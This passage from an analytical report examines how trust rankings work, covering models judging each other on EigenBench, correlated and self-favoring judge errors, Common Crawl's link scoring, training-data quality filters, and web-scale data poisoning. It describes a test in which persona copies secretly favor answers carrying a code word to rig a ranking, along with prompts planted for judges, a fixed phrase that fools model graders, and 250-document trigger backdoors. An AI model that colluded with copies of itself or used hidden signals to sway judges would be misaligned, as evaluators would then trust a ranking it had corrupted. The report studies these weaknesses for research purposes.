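| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.6% | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.1% | 8 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.2% | 9 | 7 |

Eleven of the twelve misordered pairs are among these nine models, and Kendall's tau within the group is only 0.39. The method did worst among the leaders, which are the models people usually consult a leaderboard to choose between.

One likely reason is that a judge model marks down correct answers that conflict with its own. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using one model's answers as the answer key. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself and overrated less accurate ones, especially those from its own company.

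The GPQA result is also weak evidence for the premise about good judges, because the weights were nearly equal. The top-ranked model's votes counted only 1.6 times as much as those of the last-ranked model, GPT 3.5 Turbo. EigenTrust moved less than 5% of the total vote from the six weaker models to the nine stronger ones, compared with equal weighting. A simple average would probably have produced a similar ranking.

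### Seven people judge kindness

Since kindness has no set of correct answers to check against, Chang and colleagues compared the model judges with people. Seven people, including some of the researchers, judged answers from eight models in about 50 scenarios, making roughly 400 comparisons each. The researchers measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences in how much trust the judges gave each model. This distance ranges from 0, when the judges agree completely, to 2, when they trust entirely different models.

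The average distance was 0.3133 between people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. Chang and colleagues concluded that models approximate human judgments about as closely as people approximate one another. But their first average covers all 49 pairings of the seven people, including each person paired with themselves at a distance of zero. Over the 42 pairings of two different people, the average is 0.366. The two averages nearly match only because of those zeros, and the models were on average closer to the people than the people were to one another.

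This is weaker evidence for the models than it seems, because a judge can be close to everyone without judging well. If one person splits their trust between two models 60–40 and another splits it 40–60, the distance between them is 0.4, but a judge that splits it evenly is 0.2 from each. The seven people did disagree widely, and they declared ties far more often than the models did. Their lenses pointed in such different directions that they averaged close to zero, which means no preference. Estimates from 400 comparisons are also rough. If the models' estimates rest on more data, this roughness inflates the distance between two people more than the distance between a person and a model.

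### Copies with a secret word

Instructions can change a model's score more than the choice of model does. Chang and colleagues gave five models five personas each, such as "taoist" or "corporate", and found that the persona accounted for 79% of the variation in kindness scores and the model for 21%. They then used a persona to test whether models could cheat by recognizing one another.

In evolutionary biology, a "greenbeard" gene gives its carriers a visible sign and makes them help others who have it. Under the greenbeard persona, a model was to include the word "plebeian" in all its answers and, as a judge, to prefer any answer that contained it. If both answers or neither had the word, the judge was to follow the constitution. Zero to five identical copies of this persona joined three honest ones (neutral, corporate and taoist), all running on GPT 4.1 Mini.

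The copies' scores rose rapidly as their number grew. Chang and colleagues report that the honest personas' scores were relatively unaffected, even when the copies outnumbered them. But they rescaled the three honest scores each time to keep their average fixed, so their results show only how the honest personas compared with one another. The three scores could have looked just as stable if the copies had received 90% of all the trust.

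The copies didn't always obey the instruction to favor their own kind. With a more forceful prompt, Chang and colleagues expect them to dominate the ranking once they are in the majority. The formula for the two camps suggests that they wouldn't need a majority. Suppose two copies join three honest personas and all five answer equally well, so the honest judges give the copies 40% of their trust. If the copies choose one of their own answers 95% of the time, they get 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or 89%, of the total trust. The two copies form the kind of closed group that traps the random surfer, and the basic version of EigenBench has no restarts to let the surfer out.

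A company could train its models to favor answers containing a sign subtler than an odd word. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this, because the wording of an answer can identify the model that wrote it, as the vote-rigging studies on Arena found. An answer could also contain instructions to the judge, and some researchers have put such instructions in their papers.

### Giving people a share of the vote

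EigenTrust originally used a restart set of pre-trusted peers for protection, and Chang and colleagues propose using human judges for the same purpose. People judge the models' answers but don't compete, and each person's judgments produce a row of trust shares like a model's. In EigenTrust's formula, these shares replace the pre-trusted peers, and the weight given to the person's opinion replaces the chance of a restart. In the rotating judgeship, one person with 15% of the weight would pick the next judge 15% of the time, and the current judge would pick the rest of the time. With several people, each has a separate weight.

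Chang and colleagues tried this with six models, two people and many combinations of weights. When the people had no weight, the models' scores generally fell between the scores each person would have given alone. Giving the people weight pulled the ranking toward one or the other. The choice of people therefore matters as much as the choice of trusted seeds in a search engine, particularly since the seven people in the earlier test disagreed so much.

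Giving people a small share of the weight doesn't stop collusion. In the example with two copies and three honest personas, suppose the copies now always favor their own answers, while people and the honest judges give the copies 40% of their trust. If people have 15% of the weight, the copies get 82% of the total trust. If people have half the weight, the copies get 57%, still more than the 40% their answers deserve. Unlike an isolated link farm under TrustRank, the copies write good answers that earn real trust, which they then multiply among themselves.

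ValueArena (2026), a public leaderboard that grew out of EigenBench, uses restarts spread evenly over all the model judges. This limits how much a closed group can gain, but it brings in no outside opinion, and anyone who enters more judges gets more of the restarts. ValueArena also sets the average score of three reference models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 1,500 so that rankings for different values are roughly comparable. According to its method notes, systematic agreement among the judges "still shows up as 'truth'".

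### Judges that make the same mistakes

Several studies have used questions with known answers to measure how often model judges make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies.

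A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

If the correlation between judges is r, a panel is worth at most 1/r independent judges, however many judges it has. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Ten people on the same task were worth between four and six.

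When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The panel was right 72% of the time, and its best single judge did as well. The predicted accuracy for a panel of independent judges was 94%. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, but finding that judge requires knowing the answers.

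Kohli also gave more weight to the more accurate judges, as EigenBench tries to do without an answer key. This raised the panel's accuracy on the first test from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weighting can't add information that the judges collectively lack. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering increased the correlation between their errors to 0.46. EigenBench's written reflections may therefore reduce order bias while making the judges' mistakes more alike.

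*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of one set of comparisons, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, tested a panel of 21 judges that combined several models and prompts. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

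| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, smaller open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five smaller models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The effective number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, and a panel with a higher number isn't always more accurate. The mixed panel in the last row was right on 91.5% of the comparisons by majority vote, slightly below the 93.3% of the GPT, Claude and Grok trio. On a set of comparisons about safety, the mixed panel was right on 71.3% and the trio on 68.0%, which was below the 71% that the trio's members averaged individually.

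EigenBench gives more weight to the judgments of high-scoring models. If the most capable models score highest, the weight shifts toward them, and they are the judges whose errors are most similar. If the judgments of the 37 models in its largest run were as closely correlated as those of Kohli's panel, they would count as about 2.5 independent judges. Nobody can calculate the real figure for a value such as kindness, because without correct answers there are no errors to compare.

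In the run with 37 models, quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halved the random variation in the scores, but collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce a mistake that all the judges share. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges on a small set of examples that people have labeled, and using the results to choose the voting rule. When they tried this on eight sets of factual questions, the procedure led to a plain majority vote every time.

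### Judges that prefer their own family

Language models also tend to give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern when nine judges marked the answers of 39 models, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% against 41%.

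Findings on whether models prefer their own text are mixed. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers too highly, while Llama 3 8B rated its own too low. Claude and GPT judges also favored other models from their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of about equal quality from 20 models. Eight models favored their own answers, three neither favored nor disfavored them, and nine disfavored them, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing so most strongly. More capable models were no fairer. The study relied on two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide which answers were equally good, so any bias those two share would distort the results.

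A judge's favoritism toward its own model family is hard to measure because that family's answers may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing how different judges rated the same family's answers. A simpler calculation, which compared how each judge rated different families, made Qwen judges look strongly biased and Yi judges look neutral, mainly because Qwen models wrote better answers. Under the corrected method, judges from all four families favored their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Much of this favoritism seems to come from familiarity, since judges prefer text they can easily predict, and they predict their own family's text more easily.

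This favoritism works like a weak greenbeard, and nobody has to plan it. Suppose three of EigenBench's eight models belong to one family, all eight answer equally well, and only that family's judges favor their own, by the study's average of 6.7 points. The family's share of the total trust would rise from 37.5% to about 40%. Its models would gain about 12 points each and the other five would lose about 7 each. That is enough to swap some neighboring models in the kindness ranking, where 13 points separate first from second and 8 separate second from third.

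The effect isn't consistent in EigenBench's data. When Chang and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Haiku to a set of models, Claude 4 Sonnet's kindness score rose from 1,530 to 1,543. When they added Claude 4 Sonnet to a set that included Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku's score fell from 1,427 to 1,420.

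## Web links and the choice of AI training data

The language models that judge one another in EigenBench were trained on text selected partly on the basis of links. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and offers the archive for free. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) describes it as central to most AI training. Common Crawl (2026) cites a Mozilla Foundation report in which 64% of 47 language models had used filtered versions of the archive. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) notes that more than 80% of the tokens (word fragments) OpenAI collected for GPT-3 in 2020 came from Common Crawl. OpenAI sampled its smaller sources more heavily during training, so Common Crawl's share of the text used in training was about 60%.

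### How Common Crawl decides what to fetch

A monthly crawl captures about three billion pages, whose links lead to more than 25 billion different addresses, so Common Crawl has to choose which ones to crawl. Nagel (2023), an engineer there, divided the organization's history into three periods in a set of slides titled *Common Crawl*. Until 2012 the crawler used PageRank. From 2013 it relied on lists of addresses donated by the search engine Blekko, partly to avoid spam. Since 2017 it has used another link-based score, harmonic centrality.

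Baack interviewed Nagel and Common Crawl's director in 2023. The score applies to a whole domain, such as wikipedia.org, and affects how likely the crawler is to visit it and how many pages it takes. According to Nagel's slides, the 2022 budget ranged from 35 million addresses for the top domains down to 1,000 for those ranked below 64 million. Common Crawl then ranks the pages within a domain, for example by their incoming links, and favors addresses that are new or not recently visited. Selection is also partly random, Nagel told Julius (2022) in *List of 1,000 websites*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list.

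The resulting sample is skewed. About half of the addresses in each crawl have appeared in an earlier one, partly because the same domains keep scoring high. English made up 47% of the pages in 2022. Nagel's slides list several reasons for this, including that the crawler runs from Virginia and tells websites it prefers English. Baack adds that communities with little presence online are less likely to be included, since few sites link to them.

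### Counting the steps to a page

Harmonic centrality measures how easily the rest of the web can reach a page. For every other page y, let d(y,x) be the smallest number of links a reader must follow to get from y to x. The score of x is

H(x) = sum over all other pages y of 1/d(y,x).

A page that links directly to x adds 1 to x's score, a page two steps away adds a half, and a page with no route to x adds nothing. The table applies this to the four-page graph used earlier for PageRank, in which A links to B and C, B links to C, C links to A, and D links to C.

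| Page | Steps from A | Steps from B | Steps from C | Steps from D | Harmonic centrality | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.373 |
| B | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 1.83 | 0.196 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 3.00 | 0.394 |
| D | no route | no route | no route | – | 0 | 0.038 |

The order is the same, but D, which nothing links to, now adds as much to C's score as A does. Under PageRank, D added only a fifth as much as A did.

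B raised its PageRank by moving its link from C to A, but the move leaves its harmonic centrality at 1.83, because the shortest path to a page never runs through that page's own links. The move does lower C's harmonic centrality from 3 to 2.5, which ties it with A. Hopcroft and Sheldon's hitting-time score also prevents a page from raising its own score by changing its links, but not from lowering another page's score.

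Common Crawl's 2026 post explains the measure backwards when it says that a high-scoring domain can reach many others in few steps. If that were so, anyone could raise their own score by adding outgoing links. The published ranks fit the opposite definition, that many domains can reach a high-scoring one in few steps, since font servers and similar services, which receive a great many links but give few, are near the top.

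The case for harmonic centrality comes mainly from *Axioms for Centrality* (Boldi and Vigna, 2013), which formally defined the measure and proposed three properties that a score should have. Of the eleven or so classic measures it examined, only harmonic centrality had all three. One property is sensitivity to size. Suppose that ten pages all link to one another, while a separate group of pages forms a ring in which each links only to the next. PageRank gives every page in both groups the same score, however long the ring is. Harmonic centrality gives each of the ten pages a score of 9, and pages in the ring score higher than that once the ring has more than about 4,550 pages.

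Another of the properties requires that a new link always raise the score of the page it points to, which means a bought link must raise it too. Boldi and Vigna wanted this property so that the measure would work on graphs with disconnected parts.

### How much a farm adds

Common Crawl describes harmonic centrality on its statistics page as harder to game than PageRank, which link farms can inflate. The arithmetic mostly supports this. Each page in a farm adds at most 1 to the target's harmonic centrality, however the farm is arranged, and ordinary sites already have very high scores. *cc host dataset*, a public copy of Common Crawl's May 2026 data, lists scores for hosts, which are sites such as ml.wikipedia.org within a larger domain. Hosts ranked as low as 158 millionth still score more than 9 million. A thousand farm hosts would raise a score of 10 million by 0.01%, which would move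 the target up fewer than 100,000 places in a list of more than 240 million. By contrast, a farm of a thousand pages gives its target 460 times the average PageRank.

Near rank 200 million the scores drop to 4 or less, probably because these hosts have no link from the connected part of the web, where a single link adds millions of points. If 40 million hosts can reach a site in four steps each, the site scores 10 million. Any host it links to is five steps from all of them and scores 8 million. A link farm would need eight million hosts to add as much. As with TrustRank, a spammer gains the most from one good link, but here almost any connected site can provide it, because Common Crawl's graph has no trusted seeds.

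Evidence from real crawls favors harmonic centrality, but it is mixed. *BUbiNG*, a 2016 paper by the developers of a research crawler, Boldi, Marino and colleagues, ranked the hosts in three large crawls by incoming links, PageRank and harmonic centrality. It found mostly spam and service sites at the top of the lists for incoming links and PageRank, and sites of real interest at the top of the list for harmonic centrality. Yet in the British crawl, postcodeof.co.uk came first on all three lists, ahead of Google and the BBC. The 726,240 hosts that linked to it directly supplied 55% of its harmonic centrality. The evaluators had also invented harmonic centrality, and their test consisted of looking at top-ten lists.

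Postcodeof.co.uk dropped out of all three lists when the researchers merged hosts into registered domains. An owner can create any number of hosts under a domain for free, but each new domain costs a registration fee. Common Crawl's use of domain scores to set its budgets may therefore protect it as much as its choice of harmonic centrality does. A link can add to a site's score only after the crawler has fetched the linking site. In *Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph* (Nagel 2017), 320 million of the 385 million hosts were known only because others linked to them.

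Spam still gets into the crawl. In October 2017 the crawler fetched 56 million pages, 1.5% of that month's crawl, from 70,000 domains in a cluster of spam sites that had 2.5 billion subdomains in all. Common Crawl responded by limiting the number of subdomains it visits and by looking for domains that have many subdomains despite a poor rank. One spam domain had nearly a million subdomains and ranked about 34 millionth, while Blogspot.com had five million and ranked 24th. Multiplying each domain's rank by its number of subdomains gives a result 270,000 times larger for the spam domain. The staff also watch the crawl and intervene by hand when the crawler gets stuck.

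Nagel has tried TrustRank too. In the mailing list discussion that *Page Rank in 2025* (Bertasi, 2025) started, Nagel wrote that the method needs very clean lists of good or bad sites. These are hard to get because large, respectable domains may link to spam, and a list of spam sites is out of date within a month.

### A crawler that follows quality scores

Training text needs to be more than free of spam. Developers commonly discard more than 90% of what they crawl from the web, so links may be a poor guide to the text they want. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) tested in *CRAW4LLM* whether a crawler could do better by judging the text itself.

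Craw4LLM simulated crawls on a stored copy of 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index. Each crawl started from 10,000 random pages and collected 20 million. The Craw4LLM crawler scored every newly found page with a quality classifier, a trained model that rates documents by their text. It kept the 10,000 best, followed their links, scored the pages it found and repeated. For comparison, one crawler always took the pages with the most incoming links, and another chose pages at random.

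The researchers then trained a separate small language model (411 million parameters) on each selection and gave each model 23 standard tests, scored so that guessing earns zero. They compared the results with those of a model trained on pages drawn from the top-rated 10% of all 900 million.

| How the 20 million training pages were chosen | Test score | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| From the best-rated 10% of all pages | 0.2239 | 100% |
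| Crawl guided by the classifier | 0.2133 | 95.3% |
| Random crawl of 40 million, best-rated half kept | 0.1964 | 87.7% |
| Crawl by incoming links of 40 million, best-rated half kept | 0.1865 | 83.3% |
| Random crawl | 0.1748 | 78.1% |
| Crawl by incoming links | 0.1556 | 69.5% |

Following the most-linked pages did worse than picking pages blindly. One plausible reason is that many links aren't meant as recommendations of any text. In Common Crawl's late-2025 domain ranking, googleapis.com came second and googletagmanager.com fifth, because millions of sites load fonts or tracking code from them. Links did carry some information about quality, since highly rated pages tended to link to other highly rated pages. This is why the classifier-guided crawler could find them by following links.

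Yu and colleagues estimate that the link-based crawler would have to collect 96 million pages to match Craw4LLM's 20 million. This overstates the saving, because Craw4LLM has to fetch each page before scoring it. It fetched about 46 million pages in total, 48% of the link-based crawler's 96 million. The fairest comparison in the table is therefore with the 40-million-page crawls, which reached 83.3% and 87.7%.

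The experiment also provides little evidence about Common Crawl itself. The researchers used a page's number of incoming links, which correlates closely with PageRank, as a stand-in for it, and did not test harmonic centrality. Common Crawl also sets budgets for domains and samples partly at random, rather than simply taking the most-linked pages.

A more basic problem is that the same classifier guided the crawler and defined the benchmark, so the 95.3% figure mostly measures how well the crawler found pages the classifier scored highly. The tests came from DataComp-LM (DCLM), the project that built the classifier, and its developers had picked that classifier because models trained on the pages it selected did well on those tests. The benchmark wasn't an upper limit on performance, since Craw4LLM beat it on language understanding and knowledge of the world. Craw4LLM fell far behind the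 benchmark on reading comprehension, where even the crawl by links with 40 million pages did better than Craw4LLM. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Whose judgment the classifiers copy

The classifiers grew out of a simpler use of human votes. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected about eight million documents from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points. Reddit points counted as votes for a page, as links do in PageRank. But Reddit users had linked to a limited number of pages, and OpenAI needed more text for GPT-3. It trained a classifier to recognize pages that resembled the Reddit selection, books and Wikipedia, and used it to filter Common Crawl. EleutherAI, a research group that shares its data openly, filtered its own version of Common Crawl the same way, using Reddit-approved pages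 as examples of good text.

The usual method hasn't changed much since. Developers gather examples of text they consider good, add ordinary web pages for contrast, and train a model to tell the two apart. The model then scores billions of pages, and the developers keep those that score above a threshold.

DCLM's 2024 classifier learned from about 200,000 good examples and as many ordinary ones. The good ones came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of questions and answers written mostly by GPT-4, and from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. DCLM kept the highest-scoring tenth of its pages. The classifier is a small fastText model that scores a document by its words and pairs of neighboring words, so it cannot check whether an explanation is correct.

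The AI company Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu the same year, with a quality standard that comes directly from a language model. Meta's Llama 3 70B rated nearly half a million web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and Hugging Face trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings. It kept pages that scored at least 3, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The rating instructions favored material suitable for schoolchildren, so advanced texts may get lower scores.

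A link-based ranking combines the judgments of millions of people who made links. These classifiers instead apply a standard taken from one model, or from one forum and one model, to the whole web, so any error in that standard affects every page.

### Biased and fooled classifiers

Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its ratings also did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim. Articles from other schools tended to get lower ratings only because they were less like the reference texts.

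Cruder filters have similar effects. To make C4, a popular filtered version of Common Crawl, Google removed every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. Baack cites research showing that this also removed harmless pages by and for gay and transgender people. Baack also objects to Reddit points as a measure of quality, because Reddit's users are fairly alike and some of its communities are toxic.

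Leo Gao of EleutherAI found in 2021 that raising the filtering threshold eventually makes the resulting models worse, because the remaining pages "superficially" resemble good text. Common Crawl's director makes a related argument against curating the archive itself. A researcher who wants to measure hate speech needs the pages that another user would delete.

Quality classifiers also rate test questions as good text. In 2025 the French team behind the Gaperon language models warned that ordinary quality filtering can increase the share of leaked benchmark questions in the training data. A model trained on such data scores higher partly because it has seen the answers. Developers who judge the filter by those scores would then conclude that it works.

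No one had to cheat in these cases, but cheating looks feasible. The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers are free to download, so a spammer can score a page and rewrite it until it passes before publishing it. Google and Clarivate hide their criteria to prevent this. Language models that grade text aren't a reliable safeguard. Raina, Liusie and Gales showed in 2024 that adding a short fixed phrase to a text could make a model judge give it top marks regardless of its content. Their judges graded summaries rather than training data, so the result is a warning about using models as graders but doesn't measure how vulnerable FineWeb-Edu is.

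### Search marketers discover the crawl

Search marketers are already using Common Crawl's published link scores to get their clients into AI training data, according to a January 2026 post on Common Crawl's blog. They compare their sites' scores with competitors' scores, track them over time, and try to influence them by seeking links from well-connected sites. The post's author, Stephen Burns, welcomes the development. He works for Common Crawl and also in search marketing at the software company Intuit. Burns says one link from a well-connected site can help more than dozens from isolated sites, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

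*The Hidden Authority Signal*, a post by the consultant Yesilyurt (2026), features Yesilyurt's free rank checker. In March, Common Crawl added its own lookup tool for the top 1,000 domains, which *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (Common Crawl, 2026) presents as the main new feature of its statistics site. By June, marketing agencies were selling the idea that link position affects how much a model learns about a site, as Libert (2026) told clients in *AI Visibility Starts at Crawl Time*.

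The reasoning is that a higher score brings more crawling, more crawling brings more training text, and more training text brings more mentions by chatbots. Common Crawl's rules partly support the first step, but the effect is limited. Even a domain in the lowest tier can have up to 1,000 addresses crawled, so a better rank makes the crawler more likely to visit a company's 200-page website but doesn't increase the number of pages it can collect there. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented, because its crawler obeys sites that block it and avoids overloading servers. Facebook, which ranks first in harmonic centrality, has long blocked it. The crawler also waits at least five seconds between requests, so it can collect at most about 242,000 pages from one host in a two-week crawl.

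Nobody has measured whether a site's link ranking in Common Crawl affects how often chatbots cite it. Burns notes that Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia lead the link ranking and are also among the sites that chatbots cite most, but thinks the main reason is probably that they are authoritative. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a citation may not come from the training data. In one marketer's preliminary data, the page that Google ranked first had a 46–48% chance of being cited by an AI system, and the page ranked tenth had about a 20% chance. Ordinary search ranking could explain that difference without any effect from Common Crawl.

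The scores are also an unreliable target for optimization. According to the October 2026 figures in Yesilyurt's *CC rank checker*, ten domains that had ranked in the top 7,300 a month earlier had all fallen below 94,000th place. Most had ranked about 1,700th and fell to similar positions. One shared cause, such as a well-connected page leaving the crawl, seems likelier than ten separate changes in reputation. The link graph also shrank, from 6.2 billion links in late 2025 to 1.8 billion.

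People can also buy an old reputation, because whoever registers an expired domain inherits the links people made to its previous owner. Bertasi wrote to the mailing list about a project to find expired domains worth buying, and Yesilyurt found a few with decent scores. Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that, for $60, they could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a collection built from Common Crawl. Their attack relied on LAION distributing web addresses rather than images, so that users downloaded whatever was there later. Common Crawl stores the text when it visits, so an attacker has to plant the page beforehand.

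### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to reach language models through the web is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites are awkward for people to use, the project suspected that they were meant for machines and called the practice "LLM grooming".

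In March 2025 the news-rating company NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of the answers, debunked them in 48%, and didn't address them in the rest. Seven of the ten linked directly to the network's articles. This was a stress test. NewsGuard chose the claims because the network promoted them, and it asked about each in three ways, one of which imitated a person trying to produce propaganda.

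Other researchers found much less. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, most often to point out that the claim was disputed. The references appeared mainly in answers about obscure claims that few reliable sources had covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps with whatever they could find, and that the results didn't point to successful grooming. Nordic fact-checkers who tested chatbots in their own languages that year also found little trace of the network.

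Both results are consistent with the network ranking well only where it has no competition. They also concern web search more than training, because a chatbot that links to a recent article has probably just looked it up. Crawl budgets would limit the network's reach in training data. If all 150 sites were separate domains in Common Crawl's lowest tier, they could supply at most 150,000 pages a month, or 0.005% of a crawl.

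The network may climb out of that tier if other sites link to it. In 2025 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab counted nearly 2,000 links to the network's sites on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Those links may not help it climb, because Wikipedia marks its outgoing links "nofollow" and Common Crawl's crawler respects that label. Links from news sites and blogs that quote the network carelessly usually have no such label.

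Even a tiny share of the data can be harmful. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. No honest page used that phrase, so nothing in the rest of the data contradicted the planted documents. A false claim about the war in Ukraine, however, has to compete with all the other training data about the war, unless it concerns something that almost nobody else has written about.

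## Ranking alignment research by citations, forum votes and language models

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Far more of it is published than anyone can read, so people who follow the field have to choose. Many of the papers are on Google Scholar and in conference proceedings, where citations help readers find them. Much of the rest appears on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where readers vote on posts. Language models can now search and grade all of it.

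Reading lists compiled by hand go out of date. The AI Alignment Forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!* recommends four introductory series of posts. One newcomer commented that they started with the first series because it was at the top, and found it a confusing introduction. Another reader later complained that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

In the experiment described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), four "librarian" AI agents wrote a survey of earlier methods. Five other agents read it and then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix a fault in a model's behavior. Because all five started from the same survey, they were probably less likely to try a method the librarians had missed.

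### Deciding what belongs to the field

Alignment research has no journal or index of its own, so anyone who wants to rank its papers must first decide which ones belong. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) started from a hand-assembled collection in *Understanding AI alignment research*. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, defined AI safety research and had its staff label articles by that definition. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, it then wrote simple rules, such as keyword matches, and trained a classifier on what they picked out. When the rules marked an article as relevant, they agreed with the staff at least 74% of the time.

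More recent maps use language models. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched conference papers for 216 keywords and had a model check the matches. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) ran a model on the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that three large machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019.

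| Map | Where it looked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Preprints and Alignment Forum posts up to 2022 | 707 preprints and 2,138 posts |
| ETO | AI articles in English, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 articles |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 6,442 papers on safety or ethics |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 3 conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 papers |

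The totals differ partly because their definitions of the field differ. ETO includes work on biased data and on making models explain themselves, but it normally excludes research agendas and studies of the field itself, and is less likely to include papers that mainly reframe a problem. A strict reading of its rules would exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that Roytburg and Miller say set the field's technical agenda.

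Kirchner and colleagues also tried to find missing papers automatically. They used a model called SPECTER to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that similar papers get similar lists. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the preprints in their collection from the papers those preprints cited. Given one of each, it scored the alignment paper higher 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They applied it to the AI section of the preprint server arXiv, which added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many preprints as in the original collection. Given the classifier's error rate, some of these are probably not about alignment.

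SPECTER represents papers by their text, but its developers trained it to give similar vectors to papers that cite each other, so a map drawn with it partly reproduces the citation graph.

### What citation counts leave out

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that AI safety articles average 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. The average is a poor guide to the typical safety paper, because a few highly cited papers can raise it and ETO's broad definition of AI safety includes several popular topics.

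Missing forum posts are a bigger gap in citation data. Kirchner and colleagues found three Alignment Forum posts for every preprint, with theoretical work mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. A ranking that counts only citations between papers would therefore disadvantage theory even if readers valued it equally.

Most of the literature is also recent. Of the 2,328 conference papers on safety, 9 appeared in 2019 and 999 in 2026, even though one of the three conferences had not yet taken place that year. A paper a few months old has few citations however good it is, so citation counts can't yet be used to rank some 40% of the collection.

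Even old papers with many citations may be wrong. In 2021, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reported that psychology, economics and general science papers whose findings other researchers had failed to reproduce were cited more than papers whose findings held up. The gap remained after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations of the failed papers mentioned the failures. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggested that reviewers apply lower standards to surprising results. It is unknown whether the same holds for alignment papers, but nothing about the field suggests that its readers are less drawn to surprises.

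### When a small field looks like a cartel

CIDRE, an algorithm that looks for citation cartels, compares journals with others in the same field, so its results depend on the field's boundaries.

Suppose two alignment journals each give and receive 1,000 citations, and one cites the other 200 times. If the database treats them as part of machine learning, with a million citations, each journal accounts for 0.1% of the total and CIDRE predicts one citation from one to the other, so 200 looks like blatant citation stacking. If the database treats alignment as a separate field with 5,000 citations, each journal accounts for 20% and CIDRE predicts 200.

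ETO's Map of Science draws finer borders, dividing hundreds of millions of publications into nearly 92,000 clusters based on citations and similar text, according to its *Documentation*. But a real cartel with a shared subject could form its own cluster, and its citations would then look normal too.

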